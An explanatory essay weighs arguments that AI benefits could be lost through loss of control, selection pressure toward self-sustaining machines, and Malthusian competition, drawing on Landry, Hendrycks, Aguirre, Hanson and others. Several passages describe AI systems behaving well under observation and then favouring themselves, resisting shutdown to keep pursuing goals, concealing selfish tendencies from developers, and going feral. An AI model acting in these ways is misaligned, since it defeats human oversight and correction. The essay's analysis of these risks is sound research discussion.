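On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry pointed out that bridge engineers have equations for predicting how a structure will respond to wind or heavy lorries. He thinks AI developers have nothing comparable, not even a rough approximation they could improve. He argues that, in the general case, they cannot establish that a system will be even 10 percent aligned for ten minutes.

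This claim goes far beyond Rice's theorem, which doesn't involve probabilities. The theorem rules out a perfect procedure for predicting the behavior of all programs, but it doesn't settle how well someone can estimate the risk from one particular system. Landry also calls AI systems fundamentally chaotic, but chaos prevents only some predictions. For example, we can predict that July in Paris will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next July.

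Rutt suggested sending a system a million test inputs and studying the results. If a million randomly chosen tests produce no failures, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the system fails in fewer than about three uses per million, provided later uses resemble the tests. A system used a billion times a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day. That might be tolerable if the failures are bad restaurant recommendations, but not if a single one could do irreversible harm.

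Landry accepts that testing works for a fixed range of inputs, but argues that an AI system's outputs change its later inputs. For example, people publish what a chatbot has written, and the next chatbot trains on it. Over time the system ends up in conditions that nobody tested. Developers could retest each new version, much as scientists update the flu vaccine every year, but that only helps with problems they know how to look for. Landry is most worried about harms that take centuries to appear, and doubts that anyone would know in advance what to measure.

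He also doubts that good behaviour under observation would show that a system will keep serving people, because it might seem to follow its instructions for a while and then favour itself. Rutt would watch the system closely and intervene as soon as it began to diverge from its instructions.

Suppose a company shelves a new model because its own safety tests found a problem. Rutt could count this as a success, since the tests caught the problem before the model was released. Landry could reply that the company had still built something it couldn't safely release, and that its tests might miss the next problem. A single case like this would be weak evidence about whether the underlying problem can be solved.

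### Whether small risks add up

Landry argues that even if developers reduce the risk to a low level, everything fails eventually. People might monitor the development of AI and repair each leak they find, but other leaks would appear, and their effects would accumulate. He thinks the risk of disaster over the coming millennia must be at least 99.99 percent.

He gives no yearly figure, but the idea can be made exact. Let *p* be the chance that people permanently lose control in a given year, if they still have it at the start of that year. If *p* never changes, the chance that they still have control after *n* years is

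(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the risk of losing control of a general AI is a constant 0.1 percent a year, people have a 90 percent chance of keeping control for a century, but only a 37 percent chance of keeping it for a thousand years. After ten thousand years the chance is about 0.005 percent. A constant risk of 0.92 percent a year would reach Landry's 99.99 percent within a thousand years.

The result is very different if the risk falls. In the following table, the risk in the first year is always 1 percent.

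| Risk in later years | Lost control within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 1,000,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5.1% | 7.2% | 13% | 100% |
| Falls by a tenth every year | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Failure is certain in the end if the sum of the yearly risks over all future years grows without limit, as it does in the first two cases. In the third, the sum never exceeds 10 percent, so people have about a 90 percent chance of keeping control forever. In the second case, failure is still unlikely even after a million years, so its eventual certainty may not matter much in practice.

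There are reasons to expect the risk to fall. Flying became much safer over the decades because investigators studied each crash and engineers corrected the cause. Better AI systems could also help people find faults. But the first complete loss of control over AGI might leave nobody alive to study it, and new generations of AI could raise the risk again by bringing new dangers. Even if the risk fell for a long time, a small permanent risk, for example from war, would eventually make failure certain.

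Landry's figure of 99.99 percent therefore depends on how the risk changes over time, and he doesn't show that the risk would stay high enough to support it. The calculation should also include only failures that nobody can undo. Power stations, for example, often fail, and people repair them.

### Error correction

Landry's supporters have a more specific reason to think that the risk would not fall far enough. They argue that, to remain aligned, an AGI would have to keep observing and modelling the world, predicting the effects of its own actions, comparing them with its goals and correcting any difference. But every part of the machinery has side effects, and the system would need more parts to monitor them, which would have side effects too.

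The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A hundred parts can form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500, about a hundred times as many. Larger groups add many more combinations. Correction also takes time, during which a small error may spread. The system might remove every fault it can detect and still have faults it can't detect. The supporters conclude that no AGI could fully control its own effects, and that some of the effects it didn't control would eventually kill people. In Landry's theory of substrate-needs convergence, these uncontrolled effects would tend to favour whatever keeps the machines going.

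Critics reply that an aligned AGI would foresee this danger and prevent it. They have in mind a singleton, a single decision-making body that no rival could challenge. Such an AGI could design its successors with so much error correction that they would practically never become corrupted. The Earth's fate would then depend on its decisions rather than on chance. Supporters of the argument answer that this assumes the degree of control they believe is impossible, and that anyone who wants to build such a machine should have to prove that it would stay safe.

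Neither side has shown as much as it needs to. The supporters are surely right that no system can track all of its effects, but it may not have to. A ship's captain can't track each wave but still reaches the harbour by correcting the course from time to time. The supporters would have to show that the lethal effects are too numerous or too hard to detect, and counting interactions doesn't show that. The critics start with an AGI that is already aligned, which developers don't yet know how to build.

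In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that digital copying could preserve an AGI's goals for a very long time. For illustration, suppose that each stored copy of a bit has a 1 percent chance of changing between two checks, and that the copies fail independently. If the original value is restored by majority vote, the chance of losing it falls to about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 2.3 billion with eleven. Each additional pair of copies greatly reduces the risk and costs little, so a goal stored this way could outlast any human institution.

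This is a strong reply to the claim that a system's goals must drift because its parts decay, but it is less conclusive about behaviour. If all the copies contain the same mistake, a majority vote will preserve it. A system could also keep the wording of its goal but gradually interpret it differently, as judges have done with old constitutions. Its makers could store the original system too and ask it what the goal meant, although it might not understand a world that had changed a great deal since.

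Stable goals would benefit people only if the goals were good to begin with. The same copying could preserve a dictator's aims or a mistake made early in training. If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right, the initial alignment of an AGI matters even more, because people may not be able to correct it later.

There is some evidence that AI can help with such corrections. In 2026 Anthropic used AI systems as automated alignment researchers, and they mitigated ten failures that it had set as targets. This is encouraging because the amount of such work could grow along with the abilities of the systems that need it. But people had already identified those ten failures, and supporters of Landry's argument worry mainly about failures that nobody has noticed. Success with known failures is only weak evidence that AI could help with unnoticed ones.

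### A chief executive who is too slow

A system can serve people without being under their control. A patient under anaesthetic benefits from a surgeon she can't direct. But she relies on other people to train the surgeon, check the results and stop the operation if necessary. It's not clear who could do this for humanity with a superintelligence.

The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people should not build AGI or superintelligence and should build other kinds of AI instead. In a later essay he compares people overseeing a superintelligence to a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than the executive does, so that the executive's week is almost a year for the staff. In that time the staff could develop a product, sell it and close the department that made it. Even if all of them were loyal, the executive would be approving summaries of decisions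 the company had carried out long before.

Aguirre thinks meaningful control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He expects them to lose these abilities even if the system is aligned, because it would be too fast and its reasoning too complex. If it is not aligned, they would also be in conflict with something more capable than they are. Competition makes control harder to keep, since companies and governments that wait for human approval may lose to those that don't. He allows that people might control a superintelligence if they developed it slowly, from formally verified parts, but that would mean reversing nearly everything about how companies now work.

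The comparison is useful, but a slow executive would still have some control. He could forbid certain actions in advance, or require the staff to wait for his answer before doing anything irreversible. A week for him would be nearly a year for the staff, so he would have to reserve this rule for the most important decisions. He could also employ fast auditors, but he would then have to trust them. These rules would work only if the staff couldn't get around them or wouldn't try, so the problems of constraint and alignment would remain.

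Control is also a matter of degree, and people can lose some of it to AI systems far weaker than a superintelligence. To control anything, people must be able to choose a goal, see what is happening, and act on what they see. They also need enough different responses to handle the things that can go wrong, which researchers who study control systems call requisite variety. A hospital no longer meets that condition if its managers have forgotten how to plan night shifts without software, although it could recover by retraining them.

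## Whether selection would turn machines toward their own upkeep

Losing control of a machine is dangerous when something keeps pushing it toward harm, and Landry thinks this is true of AI. His theory of substrate-needs convergence holds that self-sustaining machinery changes over time toward whatever keeps it going, because machinery that doesn't change in this way gradually disappears. The "substrate" is the physical side of AI, such as the chips, the wiring and the factories that supply them. He expects the change to end in conditions that people can't live in, so he thinks none of the gains would last.

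### From spare parts to a changed planet

Landry set out most of the steps in this argument on The Jim Rutt Show. Any machine that lasts needs someone to replace its parts as they corrode. Engineers tired of replacing a part will design one that corrodes less, and the machines that get it stay in service longer. After many rounds of this, most machines still running are easy to maintain or get a large share of the parts and power. When Rutt objected that plenty of early living cells must have been unable to reproduce, so nothing forced cells to reproduce, Landry answered that those cells no longer exist.

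People speed the process up because it gives them an advantage. A company wants its AI to beat its competitors' AI, and an army wants weapons that can fight without soldiers. People also use AI tools to help build the next ones. Landry supposes that OpenAI's staff automated a little more of their own work with each version of GPT.

Then people leave the work. Some gladly leave because a robot can do it, and fewer students learn a skill that nobody will pay for. Other work requires conditions that don't suit people. Chip factories already keep people out of their clean rooms as much as they can, because the dust and moisture people bring in ruin the chips.

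Finally, the surroundings come to suit the machines. Bodies need water, mild temperatures and common elements such as carbon and nitrogen. Landry pointed out that making machine parts takes temperatures well above 500 degrees Celsius, and often 1,500, while finished computers run best in cold, dry conditions. Choices that favour machines therefore tend to harm living things, much as road builders harm hedgehogs without meaning to. He thinks people could hand over most of their power within two or three generations, so slowly that they would not notice a good moment to stop. He expects that the damage would probably kill all cellular life within about a thousand years.

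None of these steps requires a machine to intend anything or to be very intelligent. Landry thinks systems a tenth as intelligent as people would be enough, provided that together they could maintain and replace themselves.

*Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts explaining the theory, applies it only to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient. That condition is demanding. By Landry's account, making a single phone chip takes resources from six continents, so machines would have to take over the mines, ships and power stations as well as the chip factories. Until then, people could still stop them. Rutt imagined a new religion that persuaded everyone to turn off the electricity, and Landry agreed that this would work in the short term.

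Rutt also doubted the last step. He argued on The Jim Rutt Show that farming has done far more damage to nature than computing has, and guessed that all the world's chip factories would fit into 100 square miles and all its data centres into 1,000. Landry replied that pollution spreads well beyond the factory. He added that if energy use kept growing as it has for the past thousand years, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hotter than the Sun's in less than 400 years. Getting that hot so soon would take growth of more than 5 percent a year, far above the long-run average. Rutt expects growth to stop long before then, and would cap energy use at about 4,000 watts per person, roughly the level in Portugal. The cap is a sensible answer as long as people can enforce it.

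### Instrumental convergence

Landry's theory is easy to confuse with instrumental convergence, the better-known idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to protect itself and to seek power and resources. For example, an AI system whose goal is to sell as much bread as possible would have reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't sell bread while off. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich credit the idea to Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others.

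The bread-selling system works out that staying switched on is useful. In Landry's theory no system has to work this out, because the systems that happen to last are the ones that remain. Instrumental convergence could happen quickly in a single system that plans well enough, while selection needs a population whose members differ and enough rounds of replacement for the differences to add up. A developer might deal with the bread-selling system by training it to stop when asked, but that wouldn't help if systems without this training got copied more often. Landry thinks the two dangers would make each other worse. Slow selection would keep capable machines in existence indefinitely, and one of them might start to seek power at any time.

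*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a nine-step summary of Landry's theory, argues that selection would act even on a single superintelligence with no rivals, because it can be treated as a population of parts. As the AI learns and repairs itself, some parts will happen to spread more than it intended. It would suppress most of them, much as the immune system destroys most cells that turn cancerous, but a few might survive and multiply.

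The fifth step, which supporters and critics both treat as decisive, is that protecting the original goals from selection takes more control than any system could have. The summary leaves out the proof, and a reader who asked for a link to it was asked to be patient. The summary offers an analogy instead. We can predict the pressure of a gas because the movements of its atoms average out, but we can't predict far ahead how three bodies will orbit one another, because small errors grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, a superintelligence couldn't foresee which of its parts would begin to spread.

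In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one critic replies that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. A defender of the theory responds by citing a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though two earlier disasters had led to tighter controls. But that aircraft landed safely, so it is also an example of how a well-designed system can survive a failure.

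Another commenter compares an aligned superintelligence to a villager who has been bitten by a werewolf and learns that he will kill everyone he loves at the next full moon. If he cared about them enough, he would kill himself first. An aligned AI that found Landry's argument convincing could shut itself down for the same reason. A defender doubts this, because the AI might have other goals and pursue those once it learned it couldn't keep serving people. If it did shut down, people would survive and keep any cures it had found, but they would lose its help. Landry would then be wrong about the catastrophe but largely right that the benefits don't last.

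### Ten thousand systems

Rutt restated Landry's argument with an example. Suppose there are 10,000 early AGIs in 2050, and a few of them tend to expand. By 2100 those few would dominate, and Landry agreed that this was his argument. They didn't give growth rates, so suppose that 10 of the 10,000 tend to expand and that their number grows faster than the others' by a fixed percentage each year. After *n* years, the ratio of expanding systems to the rest is

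(10/9,990) × (1 + advantage)ⁿ

| Yearly growth advantage | Share after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.7% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 11% | 93% |
| 1% | 0.13% | 0.16% | 0.27% |
| None, because people remove enough of them | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Rutt's date of 2100 is about right for an advantage of 20 percent. With an advantage of 1 percent, the expanding systems would need almost 700 years to make up half of the total. A real advantage would also change over time. Owners might copy whatever made the expanding systems successful, or new laws might make expansion harder.

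People can prevent the growth by removing expanding systems quickly enough. If 100 systems become 120 in a year, removing one in six brings the number back to 100. That is far from the perfect barrier that Landry thinks people would need. New expanding systems would keep appearing, but if one appears each year and people remove one in five of the existing ones, the number settles at about 25 out of 10,000. If people then stopped removing them for five years, the number would rise to about 70, and people could bring it down again.

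The outlook is worse if some expanding systems look harmless. Suppose that inspectors immediately remove nine of the original ten but don't recognise the last one. With an advantage of 20 percent, its descendants make up half of the total after about 50 years, compared with 38 years for the descendants of all ten. Regular inspections could make harmless-looking systems more common, since the systems that inspectors fail to recognise survive, as do bacteria that resist an antibiotic.

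The dispute is therefore about whether people could keep up the removal indefinitely. Rutt suggested an agreement forbidding AI systems from modifying themselves or growing without human direction. Landry thought this might work for a while, but he argued that machines can influence the design of their successors in too many ways for people to block them all, and that competition gives people a reason not to try.

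### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at competition among companies and among armies. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three, because customers want different systems, developers reuse designs and data, and successful systems get more copies and imitators.

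None of this requires genes. Hendrycks points to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. If successors have the same trait as the systems they came from, the equation is

change in the average = covariance of fitness and the trait / average fitness

Fitness here is the number of copies or successors that a system leaves. The covariance is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. In the example with 10,000 systems and an advantage of 20 percent, the share of expanding systems rises from 0.1 percent to about 0.12 percent in the first year. The equation works for any trait, including gentleness, so Hendrycks needs evidence about what companies and armies reward to determine whether harmful traits would spread.

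Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect harmful traits to spread. An AI agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will sometimes earn its owner more. A system that a company relies on every day is harder to switch off than one with a simple off-switch, and so more likely to survive. A system can also sell well by only appearing useful. He calls such behaviour selfish even if the system has no selfish intentions, since it helps the system spread at people's expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word even to AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AI, because people then have less control. Many generations of AI could pass within minutes, so the changes might add up quickly.

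His historical evidence is that developers have repeatedly given up safety properties for better performance. Programmers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. AlphaZero later taught itself to play much better, in ways that are harder to explain, and large language models have had abilities that surprised their makers. This is good evidence that developers will accept less transparency for better results, but weak evidence that AI systems are becoming more selfish, since AlphaZero is no more likely than Deep Blue to resist its operators.

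Hendrycks is less pessimistic than Landry about what people could do. He proposes designing AI agents' motivations carefully, constraining their actions, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation. Landry thinks no engineering could hold back the process he describes, so people's only hope is to agree not to start it.

### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding, which over many generations has made dogs mostly gentle. In terms of the Price equation, the breeders made the covariance between aggression and fitness negative. Boudry and Friederich therefore think that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody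 is choosing which variants reproduce.

Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI met that standard when Boudry and Friederich wrote. People decided which systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that then competed. Companies also borrow ideas from one another and redesign large parts of a system at once, whereas evolution in nature works mostly through small inherited changes.

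Competition between companies doesn't necessarily favour dangerous products either. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI would be harder to regulate, since a reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, while an AGI could cause harm in many more. Engineers also understand much less about the inner workings of an AI system than about those of a reactor. But breeders produced useful plants and animals without knowing anything about genes, although some of their potatoes were poisonous.

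So far, AI development has been more like the breeding of domestic animals than the evolution of wild ones. But breeders get only the traits they select for, and they can overlook important ones. People bred dogs with flat faces because they liked the look, and many of those dogs now struggle to breathe. Customers might similarly choose AI systems that flatter them or are hard to give up. It would be much harder to notice an AI system slowly making itself indispensable than to notice that a dog bites. Dogs also don't help design the next breed, so the comparison gets weaker as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. And breeders have sometimes wanted aggression. Boudry and Friederich mention fighting dogs, and expect that an army could select AI systems for being lethal.

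An AI system might also work out what its developers are selecting for, and behave well until they release it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, which is what Hendrycks's argument is supposed to establish. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would also have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and correcting it. This is a fair objection to the evolutionary argument, but a system might instead come to value its own survival through instrumental convergence, because survival helps with some other goal. Selection could then favour it for hiding this. Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper.

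Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, which they call "going feral". If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and competed for computing time and money, selection could make them selfish and very dangerous. They think superintelligent systems might instead plan their own development, having little reason to leave it to chance. That would avoid blind selection, but people would benefit only if the plan took their interests into account.

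Landry would probably reply to the breeding comparison that people won't remain the breeders. A company may have good reason to automate each step in building its next system, even if nobody there could then build one without AI. If he is right, AI could become feral gradually, without escaping from a laboratory.

### What people could offer the machines

Even a population that controls its own reproduction can live peacefully with people. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard their domestication as incomplete, yet cats get food and shelter from people and provide company in return. Flowers similarly feed the bees that carry their pollen. Boudry and Friederich briefly mention a future in which AI systems live in symbiosis with people instead of being aligned with them. Machines don't eat, so they wouldn't compete with people for food as directly as two animals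 with the same prey, but they would still need land, water and energy.

Such arrangements tend to last while each side provides something the other can't easily get elsewhere. At first, people could repair the machines, mine metals, build power stations and give the machines' operators legal permission to use them. Hendrycks considers whether AI systems might also value human judgement, because varied groups often make better decisions than a single expert. He thinks this could hold for a while, but not once AI is better at every kind of thinking, just as adding toddlers wouldn't improve a jury of adults. Landry expects people's economic usefulness to fall to zero as machines take over physical and mental work.

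People have a reason to protect nature because they would die without it. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues that machines would have no such reason to protect people or the living world. People could try to give them one, for example by building chips that stop working unless a person renews their licence every month. The machines would then depend on people, at least until someone built a chip that didn't need a licence. Selection would favour machines with that chip, so people would have to prevent its spread.

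Being useful to a more powerful species also doesn't guarantee a good life. Boudry and Friederich note that people and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the weight of all mammals. By that measure cattle and pigs have been very successful, but many of them live in cramped sheds until slaughter. Pets generally do better because their owners care about them for their own sake. Machines might care about people in the same way, but someone would first have to build them to do so, and that care would have to survive selection.

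The most valuable thing people could offer machines is probably permission to make more of them. As long as people own the factories and choose which systems to copy, a system that serves them well will tend to leave more successors than one that doesn't. A machine economy that could mine its own materials and build and power its own factories would no longer need that permission.

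## Whether competition would use up the gains

Even if people keep that permission for good and every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, competition among the owners could still eliminate the gains. A firm that can run a digital worker for less than the worker brings in has reason to run another, and so do its rivals. If each firm acts sensibly, they will keep adding workers until one more brings in no more than it costs, and the surplus is then gone.

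### Malthusian pressure

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, argued in 1798 that a population tends to grow until it consumes any increase in its food supply. More generally, Malthusian pressure is the tendency of a growing population to use up extra output until each member is back at subsistence, the least it can live on. For a digital worker, subsistence is the cost of its electricity and its share of the hardware.

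Suppose that AGI makes a country's output a thousand times larger and that output then stops rising, while the number of digital workers doubles every year. Compared with the start, output per worker after *n* years is

1,000 / 2ⁿ

This comes to 31 times the original level after five years and about 2 times after nine. After ten years it is 0.98 times the original level, because ten doublings multiply the number of workers by 1,024.

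The example is too harsh in one respect, since the extra workers would produce something. Suppose instead that output also rises with the square root of the number of workers, because they share the same land, ore and power stations. After the number of workers has doubled twenty times, output per worker is back where it began, although total output is about a million times what it was.

The result holds only if copying is nearly free. Parents take about twenty years to raise a new worker, so no human population could double every year. Resources must also be finite, or at least grow more slowly than the population. Space travel would make little difference. If a civilisation spread in all directions at the speed of light, the volume it had reached would grow with the cube of time, so it would be growing by about 3 percent a year after a century and 0.3 percent after a thousand years. Finally,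 the result holds only if no law, tax or general reluctance to make more copies limits reproduction.

Even if competition lowers the output of each digital worker, people don't necessarily lose anything. If digital workers are tools without feelings, low output per worker is not a harm in itself, and cheap labour makes goods cheaper. People lose out if they have to bid against the machines for land and energy, or if the owners must spend their gains on keeping up with one another. If the workers can suffer, their poverty also matters in its own right.

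### Hanson's copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out an early version of this future for copies of human minds. He supposes that engineers learn to scan a brain and run a working model of it on a computer before anyone can write an equally intelligent program from scratch. He calls such a model an upload.

His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy could even borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan from its wages. She has reason to keep agreeing to copies as long as wages stay above the lowest she would accept. If even a few lawyers thought this way, the pay of contract lawyers would fall close to the lowest wage any of them would accept. Many of the lawyers still working would then be copies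 of the one who accepted that wage.

Most people would refuse to live at subsistence, but Hanson argues that they would soon be a small minority, because those who accept would multiply. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with unusually flexible values. He expects the copies to give up whatever doesn't pay for itself in the long run, including most leisure and, probably, children. He doesn't expect them to become as poor as possible, since a family of copies that multiplied just for company would run out of money.

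His figures also suggest why people would struggle to outbid such workers for energy. He estimates that an upload 7 millimetres tall, running on tiny mechanical computers that nobody has yet built, could think about 260 times as fast as a person and use 16 watts. A human body uses roughly 100 watts, so an employer could get about 1,600 times as much thinking from uploads for the same energy.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes this world in much more detail. An "em" is an emulated brain. An employer trains one em for a job and copies it a million times, and the economy may double every few weeks. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives speed and copying as the two reasons ems might become very powerful. But Hanson puts the odds that his forecast is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand, according to Fitch's *So Here I Am, a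 Traveler to the Future*. A review at Econlib (2016) grants his premise about the technology but finds his reasoning not very rigorous.

Hanson has called the present a "dream time", a short period in which wealth has grown faster than population. Nearly all our ancestors lived close to subsistence, and he expects most of our descendants to as well.

He doesn't think people should prevent the change. He thinks a life can be hard and still worth having, and he compares uploads who choose many poor copies over one rich one with parents who accept the expense of children. Total wealth would also rise, and people who owned shares in the companies that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. If governments feel they must act, he would rather they tax uploads and copies than ban them, and give the money to the people who lose out. A ban would probably only delay the change. Computers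 would be cheaper by then, so the first few people to upload could fill nearly all the jobs with copies of themselves.

Hanson therefore describes a future in which Malthusian pressure is severe and some people still keep large gains. For those people, his argument counts against the claim that the benefits would be illusory, but only if their property rights survive among uploads who live 260 years in each calendar year. Hanson thinks the best protection is to let uploads live, trade and work alongside everyone else, because revolts are more common between groups that live apart. He may be right, but ten calendar years would be 2,600 years for the uploads, and few property claims have lasted that long.

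### What competition might remove

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less optimistic about similar pressures in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He describes two ways competition could eliminate what people value. In one, uploads replace more and more parts of their minds with standard modules that work better, until the economy is busy and highly intelligent but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, the workers stay conscious but give up humour, love, games and music, because time spent on these earns nothing. Our ancestors may have danced partly to show potential mates that they were healthy, but a different economy might not reward dancing at all. Bostrom presents both scenarios as possibilities, and uses them to argue that people cannot rely on evolution to keep producing what they care about.

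In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander extends Hanson's argument about uploads to competition in general. He imagines an island where rats have plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. Then some of them give up art to have more young, and their descendants gradually crowd out the artists. Alexander argues that whenever creatures compete for one thing, those that sacrifice something else to get more of it tend to win, and the rest must do the same or disappear.

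The essay's title takes the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, which refers to an ancient god to whom parents supposedly sacrificed their children. *Notes From Moloch*, a set of excerpts from the essay, explains that the name is useful because treating the system as an agent shows how little it resembles one, since nobody is in charge of it and everybody may hate the result.

Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not destroyed everything else of value: spare resources, physical limits on how hard anyone can push a worker or how fast anyone can have children, the need of firms and governments to please people, and coordination. He thinks technology could weaken the first three. For instance, copying workers would remove the limit on how fast they multiply. The exception is coordination, which technology could also make easier.

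### Rivalry

Even without population growth, the surplus can also vanish if states or firms spend it on outdoing each other. This is a multipolar trap, in which each competitor acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi counts fourteen kinds of bad equilibrium in Alexander's essay.

A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If they all use one, each farm earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every owner has the same reason to switch his filter off, and if they all do, nobody earns anything.

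The economist Gordon Tullock studied contests in which the rivals' spending is pure waste. Suppose that *k* equal rivals compete for a prize, and that each one's chance of winning is its share of everything they spend. If each spends whatever is best for itself, the part of the prize that they use up between them is

(*k* − 1) / *k*

Two rivals for a prize together spend half its value trying to win it, and ten spend 90 percent. If AGI made the prize a thousand times larger, the rivals would spend a thousand times as much and waste the same share. They would still be better off, because what remained would also be a thousand times larger. Competition like this destroys the whole gain only when there are very many rivals, or when the spending also does harm, as in a war.

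Much competition isn't wasteful. When two AI companies cut their prices to win customers, the profit they lose goes to the customers. But two armies that each buy a thousand more drones may be no safer than before, despite the money they spent. Cases between these two are harder to judge. A company that skips safety tests to release a model sooner gives people an earlier product but also a greater risk, and OpenAI's complaint that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage suggests how strong the temptation is.

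### Why incomes rose after 1800

The last two centuries are the best evidence against a Malthusian future. Since about 1800 the world's population has grown roughly eightfold, but output per person has grown more than tenfold. Better technology produced more food and goods, and as people got richer they had fewer children, so they kept most of the gain.

*Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) argues that the Malthusian long run is so long that it hardly matters. World population has risen more or less continuously since the invention of farming without stalling at a ceiling, although particular regions did come under Malthusian pressure.

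Hanson sees small families as a temporary response to rapid change. He cites the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century. If a group like that made up one person in 10,000 and everyone else's numbers stayed the same, it would be a majority within seven generations, provided that all the children stayed and had equally large families. That is a lot to assume, and Hutterite families have become smaller. Children often don't want what their parents wanted, but a copied mind starts with all the values of the original, so a desire to make copies would be passed on much more reliably than a desire for large families.

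The long run could also arrive much sooner for digital workers. Seven human generations take nearly two centuries, and governments can change many laws in that time. At one doubling a month, the ten doublings in the first example would take ten months. History since 1800 shows that a population doesn't have to use up its gains, but that outcome depended on parents choosing small families and on slow reproduction, which copying would end.

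### Whether good values can compete

Competition would do less harm if those who wanted to help people could win as often as those who didn't. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term future, has argued that they nearly could, at least in space. He imagines two civilisations that begin settling the universe at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill it with happy lives, while the "Locusts" only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy by expanding as fast as possible and creating happy lives only once there is nowhere left to go. Their probes need only carry some extra instructions. If this slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years.

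Even a tiny disadvantage would eventually matter if the competition went on forever. Shulman replies that it can't go on forever, because the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach. The Eudaimonians would also have to keep their original purpose throughout and be able to defend the territory they had settled.

People on Earth need food and land during the competition, not just after it ends, but supporting them may take only a small share of output. If output rises a thousandfold, 1 percent of it would give everyone alive today ten times the present average income. Suppose two economies could each grow by 10 percent a year by reinvesting everything, but one spends 1 percent of its output on people and grows by 9.9 percent. After a century, it is still 91 percent as large as its rival. If the spending stays fixed while the economy grows, its share of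 output shrinks and the percentage gap between the economies soon almost stops widening.

Decent agents would find it easier to compete in peaceful growth than in war. In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed several disadvantages they might have: they may refuse to lie or steal, stop to think about whether a plan is right, and have fragile human bodies to protect. In a war, they could lose everything because of a small disadvantage of this kind. But if defenders usually win, an agent with good values could hold its territory without matching everything its rival does. Nobody knows whether defenders will usually win wars fought with technology that doesn't exist yet.

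Carlsmith also separates two problems that writers often treat as one. In the first, an agreement could help everyone, as with the fish farmers, who would all prefer a lake with filters. He is fairly optimistic about such cases. The second problem is Locusts, which would reject any agreement to slow down because they only want to expand. Other agents would have to stop anyone from creating Locusts, or keep them weak, and that could take a frightening amount of control over everybody.

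He isn't sure that a world of Locusts would be worthless. They would have to be intelligent enough to build starships, and consciousness may come with that kind of intelligence. If it does, Bostrom's economy without any conscious beings is less likely, although the Locusts might still be miserable.

### Limits on copying

A limit on copying would remove the condition that Malthusian pressure most depends on. If a digital worker costs $10,000 a year to run and the first ones earn $50,000, owners with no limit will add workers until each earns only $10,000. With a yearly tax of $20,000 per worker, they will stop when earnings fall to $30,000, and the public will receive $20,000 a year for every worker in use. Selling a fixed number of licences could have the same effect. Hanson points out that if each copy counts as a person, such a tax takes money from the poor and gives it to the relatively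 rich.

A single country would struggle to keep the tax, because owners could move their workers to a country without one. Nearly all countries with enough computers would have to join, and each would need a way to check on the others. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling, but small ones are easier to hide and would matter more as computers improved.

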